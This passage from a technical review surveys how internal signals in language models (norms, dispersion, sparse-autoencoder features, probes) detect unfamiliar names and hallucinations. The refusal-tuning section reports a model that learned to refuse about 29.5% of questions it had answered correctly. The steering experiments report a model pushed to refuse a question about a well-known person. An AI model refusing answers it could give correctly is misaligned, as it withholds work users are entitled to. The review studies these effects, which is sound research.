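Some of the gap may come from obscure names having more tokens, or rarer ones, rather than from what the model has learned about the people. Averaging over the tokens corrects for longer names having larger totals, but it doesn't make the tokens comparable. For example, the last token of a name has more of the name before it than the first, and the mix of early and late tokens changes with length. Cheang and colleagues don't control for the number of tokens.

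The ratio is already 0.96 at the first layer, which adds to this concern. At that depth the hidden state is still close to the token's embedding, and the model has had only one step of attention to combine the parts of the name, so the gap could reflect which tokens the names contain. The further fall to 0.95 is easier to attribute to what the model has learned about the person, but it is much smaller.

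Massive activations may add some noise, even though no name comes at the beginning of a prompt. In Mistral-7B, the word "of" can have them, so a name like Eleanor of Aquitaine could have an average norm many times that of an ordinary name.

The ratios also combine all four types of question. A name's hidden state depends on the words before it, and "The birth date of" is shorter than "The name of the father of". If a model answers some types correctly more often than others, part of the gap between right and wrong answers could come from the wording. Comparing right and wrong answers separately for each type of question would remove this effect.

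Even with perfect controls, the norm wouldn't show which facts a model knows about a familiar person, because the model's hidden state at the person's name is similar whichever fact the question asks for.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, partly addresses this problem. It compares famous people and things with real but obscure ones and with invented ones, whose names are about as long as the famous ones. As a baseline, it also reports how well the remaining differences in the names predict the groups by themselves. The study measures dispersion rather than the norm, but the same baseline would show how much of a norm gap comes from spelling.

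### Alignment with the weights

Cheang and colleagues explain the smaller norms with a mechanism that Kang and colleagues proposed, in which a layer's weights produce a shorter output for a vector that aligns poorly with them. Kang and colleagues measured norms only in image networks, so the evidence that the mechanism applies to familiar and unfamiliar names has to come from Cheang and colleagues' own measurements.

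Each feed-forward network ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights. Cheang and colleagues measured how much of that vector lies along the directions to which the matrix responds most strongly:

overlap = (length along the strongest directions)² ÷ (total length)²

If a matrix keeps only the first of a vector's two entries, the overlap is 16/25 = 64% for (4, 3) and 9/25 = 36% for (3, 4).

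In both models, names that led to unassociated hallucinations had significantly lower overlap than names that led to associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a good representation of the people in the associated cases during training, but not of those in the unassociated cases.

The result fits the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation at one layer, chosen because the norm gap was largest there. The overlap also concerns only what a single feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, and a shorter addition doesn't necessarily make the whole hidden state shorter. To test the mechanism more directly, one could change the overlap for a given name and see whether its norm changes too.

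### Popular and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues also used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a person appears in training text. Of LLaMA's answers about the least popular people, 94% were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations, which leaves about 5% correct. For the most popular people, 14% of answers were associated hallucinations, and correct answers were also more common.

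Page views seem to be a reasonable substitute for counts of how often an entity appears in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Wikipedia popularity with these counts for OLMo, a model whose training data are public. The rank correlation was 0.82 for people and averaged 0.76 over five kinds of entity.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects how often a person appeared in training, not whether the answer is true. The claim about truth follows from the ratio of 0.99 for associated hallucinations. The claim about frequency combines two separate findings, that the model produces more unassociated hallucinations about obscure people and that these hallucinations have smaller norms on average. Both findings could be true even if page views and norms were only weakly related across people.

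The relationship may also vary between models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise real entities and compared the probes' scores with page views. The average rank correlation was 0.57 in Bielik-11B but only 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. In Qwen and Gemma, the scores separated real entities from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous entities from obscure ones. Although these are probe scores rather than norms, they are a reason not to generalise from two models.

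### Do common tokens have larger norms?

The evidence relating frequency to norm is more direct for single tokens than for people, and it doesn't show that common tokens have larger norms. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had clearly smaller embeddings than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's entries. LayerNorm evens out these differences in size, but the paper finds that information about the token's count remains.

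Results for BERT, an older text model, are less consistent. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Liang and colleagues that found a negative correlation between norm and word frequency, and a 2023 study by Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues that found words with larger average norms were more frequent.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that the answer can depend on whether one measures a model's input or output embeddings. Many models use one table of embeddings to read tokens and another to score possible next tokens. Early in the training of OLMo-1B, nearly all input embeddings had norms between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of token frequency. The norms of the output embeddings increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. Tied models, which use a single table for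 both purposes, had the same pattern as the output embeddings.

If rare tokens have larger embeddings in some models, this would shrink the gap that Cheang and colleagues found, and the true effect of familiarity could be larger than 5%. If rare tokens have smaller embeddings, token rarity could account for much of the gap. Without a control for tokens, we can't tell which applies to LLaMA and Mistral.

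### Tokens that the model never saw

A small norm does indicate missing training for some tokens. Developers usually build the list of tokens separately from the model, using a smaller body of text, so some tokens on the list hardly ever occur in the model's training text. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a group of "glitch tokens" that can make a model produce garbled or bizarre output.

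Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find such tokens from the norms of their input embeddings. In an untied model, which has separate input and output tables, the training text changes an input embedding only when its token appears. If the developers apply weight decay to the input table, every embedding in it also shrinks at each step, so an embedding that receives no other updates moves towards zero. Without weight decay, that embedding stays near its small starting value.

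They checked the idea on OLMo, where they could count how often each token appeared in the training text, and the norm followed the counts over ten orders of magnitude. They also prompted the model to repeat each token and called it under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. This definition fit 191 of the 49,575 tokens. Testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175 of them.

The method also found under-trained tokens in the two model families that Cheang and colleagues studied. Among the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious, the repetition test confirmed 556 of 2,540 as under-trained in Llama3 8B and 53 of 637 in Mistral 7B v0.3. The test did not confirm most of the candidates, so the norm is good for ranking tokens, but the choice of threshold still matters.

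Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, worked out how far an unused embedding shrinks:

final norm = starting norm × product over all steps of (1 − learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the norm by 0.99996. Over about a million steps with a normal learning rate schedule, the norm falls to around 10⁻¹². A model called OLMoE had 251 near-zero embeddings, and none of those tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training text. Every token that did appear in the sample had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60.

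This works only in untied models. In a tied model, scoring the next token updates every embedding at every training step, even for tokens that never occur. Among 291 open model repositories, Liu and colleagues found usable tokens with near-zero embeddings in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. The relationship can even reverse in GPT-2, which has tied embeddings. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that many of GPT-2's large-norm tokens are rare, including glitch tokens.

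The signal also disappears quickly inside a transformer. Liu and colleagues found that when other tokens come before the unused one, the first layer's attention adds vectors of ordinary size from those tokens, which brings the hidden state to a normal scale. A detector that reads a middle layer could therefore miss a token that never appeared in training, even though the token is obvious in the embedding table.

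Embedding norms can't identify unknown people because the model stores an embedding for each token, not for each person. "Brenda" and "Johnston" are both common in training text, so their embeddings have been updated many times whether or not the model has learned about a Brenda Johnston. Weight decay shrinks the embedding of an unused token, but an unknown combination of well-known tokens has no stored embedding to shrink.

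### From the name to the answer

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the person has to reach that token from the name. Cheang and colleagues traced this path by changing one part of the computation at a time and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. For correct answers, the parts that mattered most were the early feed-forward networks at the name, attention from the name to the last token in the middle layers, and the last token's hidden state in the late layers. The same parts mattered for associated hallucinations, but changing them had less effect on unassociated ones.

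They also measured the norm of the information that attention carries from the name to the last token, which is distinct from the norm of the name's hidden state. At each layer, they multiplied the transformed hidden state of every name token by the attention it receives, summed the results over tokens and attention heads, and took the length of the sum. In the middle layers of both models, this attention-contribution norm was large for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and consistently smaller for unassociated hallucinations.

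When little information from the name reaches the last token, that token's hidden state depends mostly on the wording of the question. The last-token hidden states of unassociated hallucinations were therefore similar to one another. At layer 25 of LLaMA, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for associated hallucinations and for correct answers. The model also spread its output probabilities over many possible answers for unassociated hallucinations, but concentrated them for associated ones, much as it did for correct answers.

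Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors. They trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers.

| Signal | Unassociated, LLaMA | Associated, LLaMA | Unassociated, Mistral | Associated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
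| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The paper's appendix gives different Mistral figures for the name probe and for page views, so those two rows are less certain.

All five signals detect unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly, though the best probe is still somewhat better than chance on associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe on LLaMA's last token caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Training on a mixture of both kinds didn't solve the problem, since it lowered the AUROC from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

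These results don't show that the norm would do equally well. Cheang and colleagues normalised the hidden states before training the probes. If that step gave every vector the same length, the probes could use only the vectors' directions. Page views, which require no access to the model, came within 0.04 of the name probe in LLaMA.

### Results that follow from the labels

Some of these differences come partly from the way Cheang and colleagues divided the errors. They defined an error as unassociated if blocking attention from the name had little effect on the output. One would therefore expect these errors to show a smaller attention contribution and weaker effects when the researchers intervene on the same path.

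The spread-out probabilities also result partly from how the labels are defined. With the name blocked, the model has little information, so it gives some probability to many possible fathers or birth dates. If blocking the name barely changes the output, the original output must have been similarly spread out. An answer therefore almost has to have low probability to be labeled an unassociated hallucination, which makes low probability look like a better signal than it might with other labels.

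This problem affects the name's norm less. The norm ratios compare the name's hidden states, which don't change when attention from the name to the end of the prompt is blocked. The labels don't force those hidden states to have smaller norms.

Cheang and colleagues also support their account with behavioural evidence. They sampled five answers to each question and scored how well the answers agreed. In both models, this gave an AUROC of about 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. However, spread-out probabilities also make sampled answers disagree, so this test isn't fully independent of the labels. The Wikipedia page views are stronger evidence because the model's attention can't influence them.

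### Training a model to refuse

Refusal tuning is extra training that teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues applied it to each kind of error separately, using 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The table shows how often LLaMA then refused new questions of each kind.

| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated | Refused: associated | Refused: correct |
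|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

Training the model to refuse unassociated hallucinations worked well for new errors of that kind. But the model then refused questions that led to associated hallucinations only about as often as it refused questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations barely worked, even for errors of the same kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states of associated hallucinations, which vary with the person the question is about and have no shared pattern from which the model could learn when to refuse.

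If the refusal rates in the first row held for all 12,293 questions and the remaining answers stayed the same, LLaMA would answer 39% of the questions, and the error rate among its answers would fall from 71% to 49%. Associated hallucinations would make up 43% of its errors, up from 16%, because the tuning mostly removes the other kind.

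## Is familiarity carried by the size, the spread or the direction of the hidden state?

The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same size, an L2 norm of 2, but they differ in spread because all the activity is in one unit in the first and divided equally among four units in the second. The vector (0, 2, 0, 0) has the same size and spread as (2, 0, 0, 0), but it points in a different direction because a different unit is active.

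The hidden states for familiar and unfamiliar names could differ in size, spread or direction. Cheang and colleagues found a difference in size of only about 5%. Studies of spread and direction report much clearer differences, though with other models and names.

### Two measures of dispersion

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the activation entropy both start from each unit's share of the squared activity:

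share = entry² ÷ sum of all squared entries

IPR = sum of share²

activation entropy = −sum of (share × ln share)

For (2, 0, 0, 0), one share is 1 and the others are 0, so the IPR is 1 and the entropy is 0. For (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 1/4, so the IPR is 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 and the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. A high IPR and a low entropy both mean the activity is concentrated. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active units, which is 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

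Neither measure depends on the norm. Multiplying every entry by ten multiplies each square and the sum of squares by 100, so each entry's share of the sum stays the same. Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm, by contrast, mixes size with dispersion, because it divides the total activity by the number of active units.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), Grzegorz Brzezinka applied both measures to Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The names came from four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names (such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski), 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones (like "Roman Lewandowicz"). Every model received 504 short questions in Polish, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka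 took the main measurements at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The measured vector held the activations of the units inside a feed-forward network, not the hidden state in the residual stream. The network takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as its input. Because a few massive activations could dominate either measure, Brzezinka capped the activations at their 99th percentile.

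The table gives the AUROC for athletes. Each dispersion score comes from the best layer and the better of the two measures. The probe uses the residual stream instead.

| Model | Famous vs invented, dispersion | Famous vs invented, probe | Famous vs obscure, dispersion | Obscure vs invented, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
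| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Dispersion also separated famous from invented names in the other three domains, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 1.00.

Choosing the best of 32 to 60 layers inflates the score. To measure by how much, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the best dispersion score was below about 0.70 or 0.71, and none reached the real scores. Brzezinka also chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested them on the other half, which gave average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97.

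The contrast between famous and obscure athletes is the strongest evidence that the signal reflects familiarity. All of these names are real, so odd invented spellings can't explain a score of 0.97 or more. Name length can't explain it either, because token count alone had an AUROC of about 0.69 for this contrast in the two smaller models and about 0.52 in the two larger ones.

A pure measure of familiarity should fail to separate obscure names from invented ones, since the models know almost nothing about either. The 1.5B model's score of 0.70 is no better than shuffled labels would give. The larger models score somewhat higher, perhaps because their activations reflect something odd about the invented names or because the models know a little about the obscure people.

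Brzezinka's study shows that a measure with the norm removed can detect familiarity. It did not test the plain norm of any vector, so we don't know how well the norm would have detected familiarity on the same names.

### Layers, caps and the sign of the effect

The result is less ready for practical use than the table suggests. In the 1.5B model, the activation entropy at layer 22 scored 0.95. In a check on an earlier version of the athlete list, the same layer scored 0.73 without the cap and 0.51 with a cap at the 95th percentile. At each of the four settings, some other layer scored at least 0.89, but the best layer changed with the cap. The 99th percentile gave the best results. Brzezinka ran this check only on the smallest model. The IPR scored higher than entropy in the 11B model (0.97 against 0.90), but entropy was at least as good in the other three models.

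Measuring dispersion requires no training, but choosing the layer and the measure for each new model would still require labelled names, and so would finding out which way the effect goes. Brzezinka reports either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a score of 0.95 could mean that unfamiliar names have more dispersed activity or less. Brzezinka expected unfamiliar names to have more, and suggests sending questions with high dispersion to a search engine, but the published scores don't confirm the direction.

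With 42 names in each group, differences of less than about 0.05 between models mean little. The contrast is also easy, because the dataset has famous and obscure people but no moderately well-known ones. One person designed and ran the study, and only Claude models graded Bielik's answers.

A control with two of Google's Gemma-4 models gives some evidence that dispersion measures familiarity. Averaged over the four domains, dispersion separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. The scores were lowest for athletes and musicians, who are mostly famous in Poland. Under strict grading, the two models gave fully correct answers about only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes, so a measure of familiarity should separate these athletes less clearly from invented names.

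### Wrong answers about famous people

The Bielik models often recognised a famous athlete but still got the facts wrong. Small models, for example, credited Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. Under a strict standard, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 from the smallest model to the largest. A more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and cut-off sentences, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The dispersion scores were high in all four models, so recognising a name and knowing the facts don't improve together.

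Among the famous athletes, dispersion barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In the 11B model, its AUROC was 0.68, about the same as the 0.70 from the entropy of the first answer token. In Brzezinka's eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better dispersion measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78, and the probe between 0.58 and 0.93. A single shuffle of the labels gave scores between 0.67 and 0.82, so most of these results could be due to chance. The probe's 0.93 in the 11B model is more promising, but the smaller group had only nine athletes.

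Semantic entropy approaches the problem from the model's answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, then computed

semantic entropy = −sum of (share of each group × ln share)

In its simplest form, a group's share is the fraction of the answers that fall in it. If all ten answers give the same birthday, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date and three give another, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Unlike the activation entropy, this entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it depends on the output probabilities and requires running the model several times.

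Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. A probe on the final hidden state and the ordinary entropy of the wording both scored 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that change from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. Mistakes in grouping the answers can also make a correct model look uncertain, as in one example where "1998" and "1 October 1998" were treated as different answers.

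Brzezinka used five samples instead of ten. Semantic entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below dispersion. In the three larger models, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. That is clearly higher than dispersion, but the two methods were scored on different sets of athletes. The semantic entropy scores cover all 126 athletes, including 84 obscure or invented ones about whom a right answer was unlikely or impossible. The dispersion scores cover only the 42 famous athletes, which is a harder test. Semantic entropy may still be better at detecting wrong answers, but these figures don't show by how much.

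Bielik's behaviour hardly reflected the difference in its activations. Among 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, an automatic check found two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but with the same questions, the larger Gemma-4 model refused all five times for 24 invented, 28 obscure and 7 famous athletes.

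### More concentrated or less?

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that the last hidden state of language models is sparser when the input is less familiar. Brzezinka expected the opposite, that recalling knowledge would activate a compact set of units and inventing an answer would spread activity widely. That would match the image classifiers in which familiar pictures strongly activated a few units.

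Their main measure is the share of the squared activity held by the largest 10% of a vector's entries. Like the IPR, it doesn't depend on the vector's norm. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, both in a set of 500 and in a sample of 10,000. In other Qwen models, activity also became more concentrated when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, lengthened the text, or gave the models a text that contradicted what they had learned.

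Jin and colleagues link this to familiarity using a small transformer they trained on invented facts. Its hidden states became more concentrated early in training, then more evenly spread as it mastered the data. They conclude that representations of familiar inputs become rich and widely distributed, while those of unfamiliar inputs stay concentrated.

The two accounts may not conflict directly. Jin and colleagues measured the end of the residual stream and found a clear effect only in the final layers, whereas Brzezinka measured feed-forward units and found most of the best layers in the middle of the network. A hard mathematics problem also differs from an unknown name. Still, it isn't safe to assume that high dispersion means unfamiliarity in a new model. Jin and colleagues also describe their effect as noisy for individual inputs and clear only across a dataset, so it would be hard to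 use it to decide whether to trust a single answer.

### Directions for known and unknown names

Dispersion ignores which units are active, but that may be where most of the information lies. Ferrando and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

hidden state ≈ constant + 3 × (vector A) + 2 × (vector B) + …

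Each vector in the dictionary is a direction in the hidden state, and researchers call it a feature. In this example, features A and B are active and nearly all the others are at zero.

Ferrando and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active for known and unknown names. The difference between the two rates is the feature's separation score, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They computed the scores separately for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four. This favours features that respond to familiarity in general over those that respond only to one kind of name, such as famous athletes.

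They found such features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, with the best ones in the middle layers. One feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
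|---|---|---|---|
| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The features respond in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed between a quarter and a half of the songs, so a single feature would be an unreliable detector. The model may also have seen some of the song titles before in another context.

The parts of an unknown name are harder to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the features simply respond to surprising tokens. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token, with the largest at 0.07. Cheang and colleagues' study has no comparable check for its norm gap.

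They also changed the hidden state to see whether these directions affect the model's behaviour. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, and could make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise decline to discuss. The effects were weaker in the other two models, and in Llama the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals.

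The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so it changed both the norm and the direction. Comparisons with other features help separate these effects. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues added ten randomly chosen features at the same strength and measured attention to the name in later parts of the model. The "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten, and the "known" feature increased it more than all ten. So the direction of the change matters, not just its length. But in Gemma 2 9B, the top "unknown" feature passed only one of the ten comparisons.

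Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of features to make a model forget. They trained it to reduce the activity of "known" features and increase the activity of "unknown" features at a particular name, such as Stephen King. The model then recalled fewer facts about the person and kept most of its other knowledge. Older methods that only suppress certain answers left the hidden states largely unchanged.

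A change in refusals doesn't prove that a direction contains knowledge, though. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) moved the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B along three directions associated with refusal. Each one made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, worked just as well. Moving the hidden states the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. In this model, the directions seem to control how an answer opens. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which could overstate the effect if some answers went on to supply a fact. In a similar Gemma model, Kazei found that 87% of the openings became full refusals when the added vector was longer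 than the hidden state, so the overstatement may be smaller there.

Directions that separate right answers from wrong ones are harder to find, and Brzezinka had the same difficulty. Ferrando and colleagues' best feature for separating them had an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma 2B. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

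### Names missing from the training text

Ferrando and colleagues' labels depend on the model's answers, so luck can affect them. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, defined familiarity by the training text instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and replaced the real names in a set of facts with invented ones from similar backgrounds. In a sample of each type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the type, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

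A probe on the hidden state at a name's last token separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers. It did worst on people's birthplaces and places of death. The invented names in those categories also appeared most often in the training text, so some of the labels there were probably wrong.

This shows that the hidden state differs between the two groups, but the probe was trained on the labels "real" and "invented", not on frequency counts for every name. Another language model wrote the invented names, so the probe could have picked up on their style. Comparing frequent and rare real names, such as Brzezinka's famous and obscure athletes, would address this.

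The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as needed but asserts only what they know. For example, someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could say "Australia" instead of naming a state. A second probe could predict, shortly before the answer, whether it would be specific or general. But Pythia mostly gave specific answers even for invented people. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of a correct general answer and a wrong specific one. The larger models assigned a higher probability to the specific answer, while smaller models assigned a higher probability to the general one.

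### Why the norm can miss a direction

A direction can hold a strong signal that hardly affects the norm. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries and consists of a background of length 100, which reflects everything else about the text, plus a familiarity component at right angles to it. The component has a length of 20 for known names and 0 for unknown ones. The norms are then

known: √(100² + 20²) = 102.0

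unknown: √(100² + 0²) = 100

The norms of the two groups differ by only 2%. If norms also vary by 5% from name to name for other reasons, the AUROC is about 0.61. A probe that measures only the familiarity direction would give 20 for one group and 0 for the other. Even if the background is spread randomly over all 4,096 dimensions instead of being exactly at right angles to that direction, it would typically shift the reading by only about 100 ÷ √4,096 = 1.6, so the probe would still separate the names almost perfectly.

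The norm can also lose the signal completely. Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names as well as known ones. Suppose each kind of name adds a component of length 20 in its own direction, perpendicular to the rest of the hidden state, which has length 100. Both hidden states then have a norm of 102.0, because the norm treats evidence of familiarity and evidence of unfamiliarity in the same way. The directions of the two components still distinguish the known name from the unknown one.

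A probe can also learn a direction that depends on the wording of the questions. When Brzezinka trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, the average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across models. But a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model. The city questions began with "What is" and the others with "Who is". When the questions were worded identically, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities in all four models, although probes trained on cities still scored between 0.82 and 0.98 on writers.

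Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared size and direction most directly. They trained one probe on the original hidden states, one on hidden states scaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, scaling hardly changed the results, while the probe trained on the norm alone performed close to guessing. Norms also varied much more from text to text in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models, so a small difference in norm between groups of texts would be harder to detect in Gemma.

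Their probes were trained to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, not familiar names. Familiarity could be an exception, because Cheang and colleagues found smaller norms for people the models knew little about. Training the same three kinds of probe on Brzezinka's famous and obscure names would show how much the norm contributes.

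## Which signals still work once the model is writing an answer?

Cheang et al. and Brzezinka took their main measurements before the model had written anything. An answer provides many more hidden states, so a detector's designer has to choose which ones to measure and how to combine them.

Once the model has written that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, all later hidden states can use "Portland" as if it had been in the prompt. Averaging the norm over the whole answer also weakens the signal of an error, because most of the other tokens carry no fact. Suppose tokens normally have a norm of 100, but the one that holds an invented fact has a norm of 60. The average is 92 in a five-token answer and 99.2 in a fifty-token one.

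Several methods average the vectors themselves, which adds a second problem. The average for a long, varied answer can have a smaller norm than the average for a short one, even if no single token has a smaller norm. For example, the average of four vectors of length 100 at right angles to one another has a length of 50, and the average of a hundred such vectors has a length of 10. Real hidden states point in more similar directions, so their average shrinks less than this.

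### Where to take the reading

| Position | What the hidden state can reflect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of a name in the question | whether the model has learned about the thing | which fact the question asks for |
| Last token of the prompt | the question, and the answer the model is about to begin | anything the model decides later |
| The answer tokens that hold the fact | the claim itself | nothing about that claim in principle, but someone has to find the tokens |
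| The whole answer | every claim | one wrong fact among many right ones |

In Cheang and colleagues' tests, probes at the end of the prompt did slightly better than probes at the name. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, compared the end of the question with the end of the answer. They gave three LLaMA-2 models a question such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", followed either by the right answer ("Nothing happens") or by a wrong one ("You grow watermelons in your stomach"). For each pair they computed

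awareness score = cosine(question, wrong answer) − cosine(question, right answer)

from the last layer's states. The average was positive in all three models, so a right answer turned the hidden state further from where the question had left it. Adding a relevant passage from Wikipedia increased the difference. Cosine ignores length, so the norm plays no part in this.

The awareness score can't be used as a detector, because it requires both the right and the wrong answer. It may also partly reflect wording. In the watermelon example, the wrong answer repeats a word from the question, which could keep its hidden state closer to the question's.

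*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared using the last token of an answer with averaging over all its tokens. The last token gave better detection, and layers near the middle of the network did much better than the first or last ones. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages only the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token. On a set of science questions, using the top 40% or 50% of tokens worked better than using all of them.

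### Distance from the training texts

An early approach carried the Mahalanobis distance over from image classifiers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied it to models that summarise or translate. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the input, and separately over those of the output. They then measured how far each average lay from the training examples and from a large sample of general web text:

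relative distance = distance from the training texts − distance from general text

The summariser was trained on BBC news. The relative distance, computed from the output states, separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.96, and from Reddit stories and chat transcripts with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own output a low probability, scored only 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where chance is 0.5. This means the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of the unfamiliar articles, even though it sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

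The relative distance depends on the norm, but not in a fixed direction. With a single dimension, a variance of 1, a training average of 3 and a general average of 1, it is

(x − 3)² − (x − 1)² = 8 − 4x

Doubling x lowers this from −12 to −32 when x = 5, which makes the text look more familiar, but raises it from 12 to 16 when x = −1, which makes the text look less familiar.

A signal that detects unfamiliar documents well can still be poor at judging answers. Within the BBC articles, the absolute rank correlation between the output distance and people's ratings of the summaries was only 0.05, compared with 0.26 for perplexity. When Ren and colleagues included the other sources, the correlations rose to 0.39 for the distance and 0.30 for perplexity. Much of the distance's advantage there probably comes from telling the sources apart, since the model summarised some of them worse than others.

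In translation, the same score failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.36. Of the distinct words in these texts, 49% also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The approach is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because its training text has no clear domain.

### Disagreement between sampled answers

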